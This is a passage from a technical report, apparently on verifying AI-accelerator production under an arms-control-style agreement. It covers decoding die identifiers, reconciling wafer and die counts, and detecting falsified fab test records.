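Each character after the "0x" stands for four bits. Written out in binary and cut at the field boundaries, the number gives these values:

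| Field | Length | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 4 | 0101 | 5, the code for the Tegra210 |
| Vendor | 4 | 0000 | 0 |
| Fab | 6 | 000011 | 3 |
| Lot | 26 | 10010011100110000000110011 | 38,690,867 |
| Wafer | 6 | 010001 | 17 |
| X | 9 | 000000110 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 000000100 | 4 |

The lot needs one more step. Lot codes in this layout have five characters, each a digit or a letter, and the software treats them as a number in base 36. The digits 0 to 9 keep their usual values and the letters A to Z stand for 10 to 35. The code N1A2B becomes

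23 × 36⁴ + 1 × 36³ + 10 × 36² + 2 × 36 + 11 = 38,690,867.

An inspector recovers the lot code by dividing 38,690,867 by 36 repeatedly and reading the remainders from last to first. They are 23, 1, 10, 2 and 11, or N1A2B in base 36. The chip is a Tegra210 from lot N1A2B, wafer 17, at X = 6, Y = 4.

The vendor and fab codes are less helpful because U-Boot doesn't list the companies or plants they stand for. The inspector would need Nvidia's key to find out where fab 3 is. The coordinates follow the test floor's conventions, so they may need the same conversion as the wafer map before they match the assembly line's records.

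The lot code also may not match the one in the fab's files. The lot number in the earlier test file, K7R2041, has seven characters, too many for the five-character code. A fab with longer lot numbers would have to shorten them or keep a list that pairs each with a code. If it kept only the last five characters, K7R2041 and M3R2041 would both become R2041, and dies from two different lots could have the same identifier. Inspectors should ask for the conversion rule when the fab declares its lots.

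The software changes some of the fuse data and adds to it to form the final number. The Tegra210's fuses store the lot code as five six-bit characters. The software compresses these 30 bits to 26 to make room for the chip code, then adds that code after checking which model it is running on. It also defines the address of a second lot-code register but never reads it, so the fuses may contain more about the lot than the final number does.

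This reliance on software can produce wrong identifiers. In the published version of U-Boot's function, a missing instruction makes the code for the Tegra210 continue into the code for unknown chips, which returns zero. A tool built on that version would report an identifier of zero for every Tegra210, even if the factory had fused it correctly. An inspector who found a thousand chips with the same number might suspect forgery when the cause was a software bug. The inspector could avoid this error by reading the separate fuse registers and applying the layout independently.

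A misread fuse can also point to the wrong wafer. Wafer 17 is 010001 in binary, so if one of its two programmed fuses reads as 0, the chip appears to come from wafer 16 or wafer 1. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the memory used for ECIDs is becoming less reliable as transistors shrink, which is one reason designers are turning to PUFs. Many chips have spare fuses or error-correcting codes to handle such errors, and inspectors should ask whether the maker used them before treating a single strange reading as evidence.

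Anyone who knows the layout can quickly check whether an identifier is possible. The lot field can hold about 67 million values, but only about 60 million are valid five-character codes. The wafer field can hold 64 values, although a lot rarely has more than 25 wafers. If an accelerator with 60 dies per wafer used this layout, only 60 of the 262,144 positions it can encode would exist on the wafer. Fewer than one random number in 12,000 would pass all three checks. Someone who knew the layout could easily invent a number that passed, so these checks would mostly catch reading errors and careless forgeries.

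### Other layouts

Other makers' identifiers contain the same main information, arranged differently. STMicroelectronics' *How to obtain and use the STM32 96-bit UID* (2024) gives the layout of the identifier in STM32 chips, a popular family of small processors. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* gives the layout for one of that company's processors.

| | Tegra | STM32 | Texas Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
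| Total length | 64 bits | 96 bits | 64 bits, of which 18 are reserved |
| Lot | 26 bits, five characters | 56 bits, seven characters | 24 bits |
| Wafer | 6 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits |
| X and Y together | 18 bits | 32 bits | 16 bits |
| Vendor and fab | 10 bits | No separate field | No separate field |

The STM32 stores its lot number as ordinary text, so anyone who displays the chip's memory as text can read it. The field is seven characters long, enough to hold K7R2041.

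Neither the STM32 nor the Texas Instruments layout has a field for the maker, so two companies could fuse the same bits without either doing anything wrong. Anyone keeping a die register would have to record the maker and model with each identifier, and look for duplicates only among chips of the same kind.

Even a documented identifier may come without a guarantee. On some cheaper STM32 models, STMicroelectronics includes the number but doesn't test it in the factory. An employee said on the company's forum that it may be badly encoded or not unique, and that customers would use it at their own risk. An AI agreement would need to require accelerator makers to test the identifier on every die and report the dies that fail.

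### The numbers a data-center GPU reports

Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have several numbers that are easy to confuse. Nvidia describes three of them in the manual for nvidia-smi, its standard tool for monitoring GPUs.

| Number | What it identifies | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The board | Printed on the board and reported by the tool |
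| GPU UUID (universally unique identifier) | The GPU | Reported by the tool, with no matching label |
| Per Device Identifier (PDI) | The GPU | Reported by the tool |

The serial number is the only one of the three that an inspector can compare with a physical label. But several GPUs on one board may share it, and if someone moved a GPU to a new board, the printed number would stay on the old one. If the chip register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues used board serial numbers, it could count several GPUs as one.

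The other two identifiers, the UUID and the PDI, belong to the GPU itself. The UUID has 128 bits, according to the software reference site pkg.go.dev. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines the PDI as a 64-bit value that guarantees the GPU's uniqueness.

Nvidia's definitions don't connect the serial number, UUID or PDI with a lot, wafer or position. The serial number is the least likely to contain this information, because it identifies a board assembled after the wafer was cut up. The UUID and PDI could in principle come from the die's fuses. The PDI and the Tegra identifier are both 64 bits long, but this is weak evidence of a connection, because 64 bits is a common size for numbers in computers.

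Inspectors could look for a connection themselves. If the PDI used something like the Tegra layout, two GPUs from the same wafer would have the same first 46 bits and differ only in the last 18. Groups of matching GPUs would be easy to spot in a list of several thousand PDIs from a large data center. Shared leading bits wouldn't be enough, because numbers that a factory assigns in order share them too. Six consecutive bits whose value never went above 25 would be much stronger evidence. If the PDIs looked random, the list alone couldn't show whether Nvidia had scrambled the fields or never used them.

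Data-center GPUs can also have an ECID. A Linux driver patch by Popple (2025) and other Nvidia engineers requests a block of information from the GPU's firmware, the software built into the device. The reply has room for two 96-bit identifiers, labeled "EcidManufacturingInfo". The Linux kernel source code contains the same structure.

This shows that the firmware has a place for manufacturing identifiers and can pass them to an ordinary driver. The code doesn't show what the bits mean or whether every GPU fills both entries. Each entry would have room for all the Tegra fields and another 32 bits, but Nvidia may have chosen a different layout. The driver in the patch receives the whole block but displays only the GPU's name. A few extra lines of code would probably make it print the identifiers too.

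Inspectors could therefore start by asking Nvidia how it lays out those 96 bits and whether the UUID or PDI derives from them. Nvidia could answer under a confidentiality agreement, and inspectors could check its answers against a few dozen GPUs from known wafers. Until then, they can use the PDI or UUID to recognize a GPU they have seen before, but they need the maker's records to find out which wafer it came from.

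### Hashed identifiers

On some newer chips, Nvidia's software returns a hash instead of the lot, wafer and position. *System ECID Information*, part of Nvidia's guide for makers of self-driving cars, describes this 512-bit "hashed" ECID. The same input always gives the same hash, but nobody can recover the input from the hash, so those fields stay hidden even if they went into it.

An earlier version of the software returned only 128 bits of the hash. According to Nvidia's *NvSys Structure Changes*, the company switched to the full 512 bits on its Orin and Thor chips for better security. A register kept for years could therefore contain both a short number and a long one for the same chip. To match them, inspectors would need to know which 128 bits the older software kept.

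A switch in the customer's system configuration also controls whether an inspector can read the hashed ECID. One of the two reading methods works only while the system is starting up or shutting down. These rules are for cars, and a data center might have different ones, but an agreement would have to prevent operators from leaving such a switch off.

Nvidia doesn't say what goes into the hash, and how much an inspector can do without Nvidia's help depends on that input. If it is just a set of fields like the Tegra's, the inspector could hash the fields for each die the fab declared and check whether any result matches the chip's hash. For a thousand lots of 1,500 dies, that means 1.5 million hashes, which a laptop can compute in seconds.

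Hashing an identifier wouldn't hide much, even from someone with no list of lot codes. Sixty million possible lot codes, with 25 wafers per lot and 60 die positions per wafer, give about 90 billion combinations, and a fast graphics card could try them all within minutes. A match would reveal the lot code fused into the chip, even if the fab had never declared it.

If Nvidia mixes in a secret value, neither method works. The inspector would need a table from the maker that pairs each hashed number with a lot, wafer and position, and would have to trust that table. A dishonest maker that answered one query at a time could choose a convenient origin for each chip. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the maker to publish a commitment to the whole table before the inspector collected any numbers.

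Plain identifiers reveal commercial information, since someone who collects enough of them can estimate how many lots a company started. A maker that refused to share plain identifiers with a foreign government might agree to share hashed ones. Inspectors could still use the hashed identifiers to count chips and spot duplicates.

### Packages with more than one die

Two logic dies in one accelerator may come from different wafers or even different lots, and each can have its own fused identifier. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs combine two large dies, which may be why the firmware's reply has room for two ECIDs, although the code contains no explanation.

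Inspectors would have to read the identifiers of both dies in a two-die package. Suppose a fab has 42 declared dies and 42 hidden ones. It could build 42 two-die accelerators, each with one declared die and one hidden die. If the inspector's tool read only the declared die in each package, it would return 42 different identifiers, all genuine and all on the list of declared dies. Counting the packages would also expose the scheme, since 42 declared dies are enough for only 21 accelerators, but only if the inspector knew that each package contained two dies.

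JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, defines a device-ID register for HBM2, a generation of high-bandwidth memory. Its fields include the manufacturer, the place, year and week of manufacture, and a serial number. The register does not include the lot or wafer, so an inspector would have to ask the memory maker to look them up by serial number. An HBM2 stack contains several memory dies on top of a base die. Each die went through wafer sort separately, and probably only the maker's records show where each came from.

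Reading the memory's register inside a finished accelerator may require the accelerator maker's help, because the stack's test port faces the inside of the package. The effort could be worthwhile, since a different company usually wrote the numbers in the register and could say whether it sold the stack and to whom.

The outside of the package carries two more numbers, which don't depend on fuses. In Semiconductor Engineering, Gerard John of the packaging firm Amkor describes a small square code on each substrate, the base that the dies sit on. The code gives the substrate's lot and its position on the panel it was cut from. A camera reads this code at every stage of assembly. The assembly line later engraves another code on the finished package and links the two in its records.

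An accelerator with two logic dies and eight memory stacks could therefore have 12 identifiers before anyone solders it to a board: two from the logic dies, eight from the memory, one on the substrate and one on the package. If the packaging firm records all 12 together, an inspector can check whether the accelerator in the data center has the same combination. Someone who replaced the lid or copied one die's number would create a mismatch, unless they could also change the packaging firm's record.

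## Reconciling test counts with declared lots

An inspector who reads a chip's identifiers learns about that chip, but not how many others the fab made. To check a fab's declared output, the inspector has to account for every die on the wafers the fab processed.

### The die balance

For any group of declared lots, these quantities should add up:

```
gross dies on started wafers = shipped + in stock + samples
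                             + lost in assembly + scrapped
                             + unexplained difference
```

Gross dies are all the complete dies on the wafers, working or not. Samples are dies sent to laboratories that cut them open or run them until they fail. Assembly losses are good dies that the packaging firm ruins. Scrap includes dies that fail wafer sort and whole wafers that the fab throws away.

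The unit is the die, not the finished chip, and a retested die counts once.

A lot spends months in the fab, so a balance for a calendar month would include thousands of dies on half-finished wafers. It's easier to follow a fixed group of lots until the fab has finished or scrapped every wafer in it. Inspectors would get their answer later, but they wouldn't have to stop the production line to count.

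### How this compares with nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar method for uranium and plutonium. States declare how much they have and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how inspectors regularly check those accounts, largely by measuring on site. For each plant, the inspectors add what arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is physically there. They call the difference "material unaccounted for".

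That gap is almost never zero at a plant that handles liquids and powders, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb. Dies are much easier to count. In a balance of 63,000 dies, the gap should be close to zero, and an inspector could reasonably ask about a gap of 50.

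The comparison fails for quality. Plutonium in a waste drum is still plutonium, and instruments can detect its radiation. A die gives off no such signal, and whether it counts as scrap depends on the test program, the limits, and what the designer is willing to sell. If a fab records a good die as a failure and removes it, the account still balances on paper. The unexplained difference can reveal dies missing from the records, but not dies that the records describe incorrectly.

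### A worked example

The production figures below are illustrative. Suppose a fab declares 40 lots of 25 wafers, or 1,000 wafers in all. They carry an accelerator die of 814 mm², the same size as the one in Nvidia's H100. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer of diameter d, with dies of area A, is:

```
dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)
               = 86.8 − 23.4
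               ≈ 63
```

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The actual number of dies also depends on their shape and the gaps between them, so an inspector would do better to count them on a wafer. Wafers of the same product normally share one layout, so one count is enough. At 63 dies per wafer, the 1,000 wafers hold 63,000.

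The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies with no defects is then given by the Poisson formula:

```
Y = exp(−A·D)
```

Here A is the die's area, 8.14 square centimetres, and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A defect density of 0.10 gives a yield of 44.3%, or 27,914 good dies. A density of 0.12 gives 37.7%, or 23,720.

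Suppose the true density is 0.10 and the fab reports results that match 0.12. It can then hide about 4,200 good dies, nearly enough to fill one of the 5,000-chip sites in the scenario by Scher and Thiergart. The fab's declared balance might look like this:

| Entry | Declared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| In stock as finished chips | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Samples | 120 | 120 |
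| Lost in assembly | 600 | 600 |
| Scrapped after failing wafer sort | 39,280 | 35,086 |
| Diverted | 0 | 4,194 |
| Total | 63,000 | 63,000 |

The declared column adds up to exactly 63,000, with no unexplained difference.

Bad luck could not explain a shortfall this large. If each die has an independent 44.3% chance of working, the standard deviation of the total is √(63,000 × 0.443 × 0.557), or about 125 dies. The number of hidden dies is more than 30 times that. Real lots vary more than this because some go through the fab on bad days. But even if the defect density varied from lot to lot with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard deviation of the total for all 40 lots would rise only to about 380 dies.

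But the inspector doesn't know the true average density. Near 0.10, an error of 0.001 changes the expected number of good dies by about 230, so to rule out 500 hidden dies, the inspector would need to know the density to within about 2%. Fabs keep this figure confidential, and it changes as engineers improve the process.

Even with the right defect density, the Poisson formula can underestimate yield, because defects often cluster and several defects on the same die ruin only that die. The negative binomial model, a widely used alternative, has an extra parameter for clustering. With that parameter set to 2 and the density still at 0.10, the yield is (1 + 0.814/2)⁻², or 50.5%. Switching from the Poisson formula to this one raises the expected output by about 3,900 dies, almost as many as the fab in the example is hiding.

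Inspectors could get an independent estimate of defect density from another product on the same production line. A 100 mm² phone chip would have a yield of about 90.5% at 0.10 defects per cm² and 88.7% at 0.12. A few lots contain enough phone chips to distinguish these yields, and a foreign phone company might have its own copy of the test results. The estimate would still be rough for the accelerator, because some designs are more sensitive than others to small manufacturing errors. It could justify a closer look at the fab, but it probably couldn't prove that the fab lied.

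### Partly working dies

The Poisson formula treats every defect as fatal, but an accelerator has many identical processing blocks, and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. The full H100 design has 144 such blocks, and Nvidia sells it with no more than 132 switched on.

A manufacturer can sell more dies by switching off defective blocks. At a defect density of 0.10, the chance that a die has exactly one defect is A·D·exp(−A·D), or 36.1%, which is about 22,700 dies in the example. If 60% of those defects are in blocks that the manufacturer can switch off, it gains another 13,600 saleable dies, for a total of about 41,500, or 66% of all the dies on the wafers.

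It also gives the fab another number to lie about. If the fab claimed that only 50% of the single-defect dies were usable when 60% were, it would hide about 2,300 dies, even if it reported the defect density honestly. The claim might be true commercially, because a company may scrap a die with 100 working blocks if it has no product to put it in. A government short of computing power would still use that die.

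An agreement could avoid the argument by treating every die as functional until inspectors see it destroyed, much as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats defective chips. Inspectors would then not need to estimate the yield, but they would have to account for all 63,000 dies, including more than 35,000 that their owner considers worthless.

### Where a surplus could sit

A fab that wants to hide working dies has to enter them somewhere in the balance, and each entry calls for a different check.

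A fab could hide good dies by falsely reporting whole wafers as scrap, since fabs do break some wafers and process others wrongly. If the fab in the example did this with 10 of its 1,000 wafers, it would gain about 280 good dies. The wafer-start log shows that those wafers existed, and the machine logs show how far each one got. If the fab says it scrapped a wafer halfway through production, later machines should have no record of it. The fab should also be able to show inspectors the wafer, or pieces of it with the engraved mark. A complete 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so inspectors could weigh the pieces to see whether a large part was missing.

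Engineering lots are harder to judge, because fabs need them to test new settings and nobody expects them to yield normal numbers of chips. Two production lots relabelled as engineering lots would supply about 1,400 good dies. The declared lots would still balance if the fab left the engineering lots out, so an agreement should require the fab to account for every wafer with the accelerator's pattern, whatever the purpose of its lot. Inspectors could let the fab experiment freely and still require it to account for the dies afterwards.

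A fab could hide the most good dies by reporting them as failures at wafer sort. The used sticky tape from assembly is unusually good evidence of this, if the packaging firm keeps it, because the assembly machine picks off the passing dies and leaves the failures behind, with a gap for each die it took. In the example, the declared yield would leave about 24 gaps per wafer, but the inspector would find 28. The fab would need about 4,200 dead dies from elsewhere to fill the extra gaps.

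Keeping these frames until an inspection would take some space, but inspectors could count them with a camera. If the packaging firm had already taken the failures off the tape, inspectors could count or weigh the loose dies instead. A die of this size at full wafer thickness weighs about 1.5 grams, so the declared scrap should weigh about 58 kg, and the store would be 6 kg short. The fab could make up the missing weight with silicon from another product, but inspectors could check for this by looking at the patterns on a random sample or reading the fused identifiers.

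After counting the scrap, inspectors could watch the fab crush it. The amounts are manageable even at a large plant. A fab that started 10,000 of these wafers a month at the same yield would produce about 350,000 failed dies a month, or half a tonne of silicon. If the designer wanted to keep some rejected dies for a future lower-grade product, inspectors could seal them in storage and count them again later. Without a seal, someone could take working dies out or put a scrapped die's number on another chip.

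The fab also needs testers, packages and memory to turn hidden dies into accelerators. The table below shows the effect of 4,194 hidden accelerators in the example. It assumes 41.2 seconds of wafer-sort testing per passing die, as in the earlier test file, and one substrate and six memory stacks per accelerator.

| Quantity | What the declared output explains | Effect of the hidden accelerators |
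|---|---|---|
| Tester time for passing dies at wafer sort | 271 hours | 48 hours more |
| Package substrates | 23,600 | 4,194 more |
| Memory stacks | 141,600 | About 25,200 more |
| Failed dies in storage | 39,280 | 4,194 missing |

Tester time is the weakest of these checks. Forty-eight hours is only two days on one machine, which could go unnoticed among retests and repairs on a busy test floor. Some testers also handle several dies at once, which changes the calculation. Later tests may provide stronger evidence. If each finished chip went through half an hour of system-level testing, the hidden chips would need about 2,100 hours of socket time.

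If the fab skipped wafer sort for the hidden dies, the memory check would become stronger. At a yield of 44.3%, the fab would have to package nearly 9,500 untested dies to get 4,194 working accelerators. That would use about 57,000 memory stacks instead of 25,200, and most of them would be packaged with a faulty processor.

Memory and substrates are better evidence because other companies usually make them. The hidden accelerators increase consumption of both by about 18%, and inspectors can count memory stacks without knowing the defect density. They would compare the memory maker's sales with the packaging firm's declared output and remaining stock. This check is weakest when the memory maker is in the same country as the fab, because it might leave a delivery out of its records. The packaging firm could also use stacks it bought for another accelerator, so inspectors would need figures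 for every product that uses those stacks.

These checks work only after somebody packages the dies. The 4,194 loose dies weigh about 6 kg, and someone could store them in a cupboard for years without using any memory stacks. Until the dies are packaged, the inspectors would depend on the gaps in the tape and the count of failed dies.

Inflated assembly losses can also defeat the memory check. Suppose the packaging firm ruins 600 accelerators but reports 1,200. The false report hides 600 working accelerators and accounts for the 600 substrates and 3,600 memory stacks inside them, so the firm's purchases would match its records. Inspectors would have to see the ruined packages and compare the identifiers on their substrates and memory with the purchase records. They would have to check samples the same way, because a laboratory that cuts a chip open should still have the pieces.

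### Wafers outside the test system

Suppose the fab makes a 41st lot and never enters it in the test system or the declared wafer-start log. The lot has 1,575 dies, of which about 700 work. None of the lot's dies appears on either side of the balance, so the declared 63,000 dies still add up and the scrap store is still complete. Even an inspector who retested every declared die would find nothing wrong.

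To catch this lot, the inspector needs a count of wafers from outside those records. Deliveries of blank wafers can provide a starting count, but it is too coarse to reveal a small diversion. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month could hide 25 among ordinary breakages and test pieces. Deliveries also don't show which product the fab made, because the same blanks can become accelerators or phone chips.

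Lithography gives a more specific count. A machine patterns each layer by shining light through a mask made for that layer of that product. A thousand finished wafers need at least a thousand passes under each mask, and an extra lot adds 25 to each mask's total. Fabs sometimes strip a faulty pattern and expose the wafer again, which adds different amounts to different layers, so the lowest total for any layer is the tightest upper limit on the number of finished wafers. If the fab has several copies of a mask, the inspector has to add their totals.

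The lithography logs are separate from the test system, but the fab writes and controls them too. Inspectors could install their own counters, or keep the masks in a sealed store and record each removal. A determined government might secretly make a duplicate set of masks, but that would be expensive and involve more people who might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and list chip production among the claims these methods could help verify. An operator who remembers an unlisted lot could be more useful than another copy of the fab's records.

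The account also has to cover the right set of buildings. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two buildings run by the Chinese foundry SMIC that US export rules treat as separate fabs. One is on a US trade blacklist, while the other can import some restricted tools because it officially runs only older processes. An automated overhead track can carry wafers between the two. The analysts strongly suspect that the buildings share work, but the track shows only that they could.

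If inspectors kept an account for only one of those buildings, a wafer could start next door, pass through the declared building for a few steps, and leave without joining a declared lot. Inspectors would need to treat the two buildings as one fab or count every wafer that crossed between them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections, where the older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Under a stronger system that followed, states also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as neighbouring ones, and inspectors can visit them.

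Complete wafer records may not identify the real customer. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other companies, including Bitmain and Sophgo. TSMC could have accounted for every die on those wafers without knowing who would receive them.

### The US foundry rule as a precedent

A US export rule already relies on packaging firms to vouch for the chips they handle. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to stop customers from ordering AI chips under false descriptions. Lawyers call it the foundry due-diligence rule. It took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance required from 31 January.

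The rule covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export one, the rule presumes that it is a controlled data-center chip. The original version gave companies three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The chip's designer is on a US list of approved designers or qualifies as "authorized", a status that depends mainly on where the company has its headquarters.
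- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm on a US list of approved firms makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The rule calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. If a process fits 100 million per square millimetre, an 814 mm² die counts as about 81 billion transistors, and the limit of 30 billion corresponds to 300 mm² of silicon. A packaging firm that knows the process needs to do little more than measure the dies to check the count.

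The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this measure because a foundry often can't tell how powerful a finished product will be. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file may not show the performance anyway. A customer could also order dies just below a threshold and have another company combine them in one package. The packaging firm is better placed to know because it handles all the dies that go into the product.

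The rule gives inspectors a useful precedent for holding a packaging firm accountable for physical facts. But the firm attests only to a property of the package, and a die balance would also require it to report how many dies it received, how many it used, and what happened to the rest. An agreement could add this information to the same form, since the firm's transfer records should already contain it.

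The rule does require foundries to file quarterly reports on the models and quantities of controlled chips they sell for authorized designers. But this requirement doesn't cover designers on the approved list, which includes Nvidia and AMD, so the reports leave out most of the world's AI accelerators. The reports also cover sales rather than wafer starts or scrap.

Another limit is that the 24 approved packaging firms include TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also manufacture chips. When one of them packages its own wafers, the attestation adds no second company to the chain.

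A narrower form of the rule is still in force in December 2026. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December. Those that apply can remain authorized for 180 days while they wait.

A larger change came on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and left designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean trade newspaper report, attestations from foundries and packaging firms no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or one of the countries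 the US groups as security concerns, which include China and Russia. These companies can now overcome the presumption only through an approved or authorized designer. Attestations still count for designers elsewhere.

The November rule also removes the worldwide licence requirement that the original presumption relied on. Companies instead need licences for particular countries and uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

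이 explains that the November change is meant to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit. A packaging firm could attest truthfully to every piece without knowing what the customer planned to build. Morrison Foerster points out that whether the routes are lost depends on where the designer or its parent is based, which suggests that the US government doubts the customers rather than the packaging firms.

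Outside testing is a stronger check than an attestation, and US export policy has begun to use it too. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) can approve exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, on conditions that include testing of the chips' specifications by an independent laboratory. Such a laboratory could also retest a sample of declared scrap, provided the inspectors chose the dies.

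An AI agreement would have more trouble deciding whose attestations to accept. The 2025 rule bars packaging firms based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries from the approved list because they are "at risk of facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". Under an agreement that covered China, inspectors would have to deal with those firms. They could accept the firms' figures as a declaration but would still need to count the frames, scrap and memory stacks themselves.

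## Detecting test records that were invented or altered

A die balance can add up even when the records behind it are false. A fab could falsify those records in three ways, and an inspector can check for each with a different comparison.

| Deception | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Marking good dies as failures | The fab reports 39 good dies on a wafer that has 42 | Each die's bin with its measurements, its test time and its neighbours, and then with a retest |
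| Inventing or omitting whole lots | The fab files phone-chip results for wafers that held accelerators | Test files with tester schedules, probe-card counters, acceptance data and the wafers themselves |
| Editing true records later | An employee marks a smuggled chip as scrapped | The current file with older copies or a published commitment |

A fab that makes accelerators in secret has a reason to invent test records. If it leaves an accelerator lot out of its records, 25 blank wafers and many hours of machine time have no explanation. The fab can account for both by filing invented phone-chip results for those wafers.

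Yield figures can also be false for reasons unrelated to an agreement. TechPowerUp (2022) reported allegations that Samsung employees had falsified yields on the company's 3, 4 and 5-nanometre processes to get those processes approved for commercial production. Samsung played down the matter and began an investigation. SamMobile (2025) relayed claims that some Samsung engineers and managers had inflated yields and under-reported defects to meet targets. These are only allegations, but they describe overstated yields, whereas a fab hiding chips would understate them. If staff reported a 70% yield on a lot of 1,500 dies when the true yield was 65%, an inspector would conclude that 75 good dies were missing, although those dies never existed.

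### Timing, retests and program versions

STDF has fields for each die's test time and each wafer's start and finish times, so inspectors can check whether the tests fit into the time available. If a fab changed a good die's bin to show that it failed the opening contact test but forgot to change its test time, the file would record, say, 41 seconds of testing when the program should have stopped at once.

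A careful forger would also shorten the recorded test times. In the earlier excerpt, relabelling three good dies this way would remove about two minutes from the recorded tests, but the wafer would still have taken 36 minutes. A two-minute gap on one wafer is weak evidence, because probers stop for cleaning and realignment. But over hundreds of wafers, the time between tests shouldn't depend much on how many dies failed. If it grew by about 41 seconds with each extra failure, some of the dies recorded as failures probably ran the whole test program.

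The records for an invented lot of 25 such wafers would have to show 15 hours of tester time. A probe card can be in only one machine at a time, so inspectors could put all the declared files on a calendar and look for overlaps. An omitted lot would leave a gap, perhaps a tester that supposedly stood idle for 15 hours with no maintenance entry. Test floors also count how often each probe card touches down, because the needles wear out. If the card tests one die at a time, an omitted lot of 1,575 dies adds at least 1,575 touches to that count. Clocks can be wrong and testers do stand idle, so inspectors should ask about a single gap rather than make an accusation.

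An honest fab would rarely skip retesting a die after a contact failure, because a retest takes less than a minute and can save a die that will go into a product worth tens of thousands of dollars. Many contact failures with no retest therefore suggest that someone withheld the retest records. Real contact failures also become more common as the probe card's needles get dirty and contact resistance rises, then less common after cleaning. Failures that someone entered at random would not follow this cycle.

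Inspectors can look for tightened limits by listing every limit in the files by date. The program's revision number is a poor substitute, because the fab can leave it blank or forget to change it. A limit that tightened just before the yield fell would need an explanation, but the reason could be honest. For example, a designer might tighten a limit after customers return faulty chips, and should be able to produce the instruction it sent to the test floor.

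### Patterns across the wafer

Neighbouring dies usually have similar measurements, because deposition, etching and heating vary gradually across a wafer. An inspector can therefore predict what a die should have measured. A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at one die from the values at others. It typically rates the similarity of two dies a distance *d* apart with a formula such as:

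```
similarity = θ₁ · exp(−d²/θ₂)
```

The software fits θ₁ and θ₂ to the measurements. A small θ₂ makes similarity fade quickly with distance, so only close neighbours influence the prediction. The model also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

Shintani, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Wafer-level Variation Modeling for Multi-site RF IC Testing via Hierarchical Gaussian Process*, used this approach to reduce the cost of testing radio chips made on a 28-nanometre process. They used production data from one wafer in each of six lots, with about 6,000 chips per wafer, after removing the faulty chips. For the sixth lot's wafer, they gave three models the values of one measurement for a random 10% of the chips and used the models to predict the values for the rest. The table shows the average error as a share of the difference between the wafer's highest and lowest values.

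| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 18.59% |
| Separate models for groups of chips, with the groups taken from the first lot | 13.43% |
| Separate model for each position on the probe card | 0.69% |

The test equipment explains most of the difference. The probe card touched 16 chips at once, and the circuitry at each position shifted the reading by a different amount, so two neighbouring chips could have quite different values. A forger who invented readings that varied perfectly smoothly across the wafer would miss these jumps. An inspector could also be wrong to assume that the shifts never change, because they stayed fairly steady for two lots and then moved sharply from the third.

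Inspectors might use the same method to check a whole wafer after measuring only part of it themselves. When Shintani and colleagues used the model to choose where to measure next, 18 touchdowns, about 3% of those in a full test, brought the average error down to 0.80%. With randomly chosen touchdowns, the error was still 5.03%. An accelerator wafer would be harder to predict because it has only about 60 dies, each nearly three centimetres across, so a 10% sample is only six dies. Inspectors would have to measure a larger share of the dies or compare many wafers.

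A prediction also can't rule out a defect in one die. If a die's neighbours draw about 10 amps at idle and its record shows 15, a particle may have damaged the die, or someone may have invented the number. The inspector would look for an unusual number of these isolated failures and then retest some of the dies.

Some defects repeat across the wafer because the lithography machine prints the same mask many times. Each print normally covers up to 26 by 33 millimetres, enough for about eight phone chips of 100 mm². A flaw at one position in the mask can then ruin every eighth chip, in a regular grid. To pass as real, an invented lot of phone chips should show the same grid as real lots made with that mask. The check works less well for an 814 mm² accelerator, which fills nearly the whole mask. A mask flaw would then affect the same part of every die, so inspectors would need the detailed logic-failure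 records rather than the wafer map.

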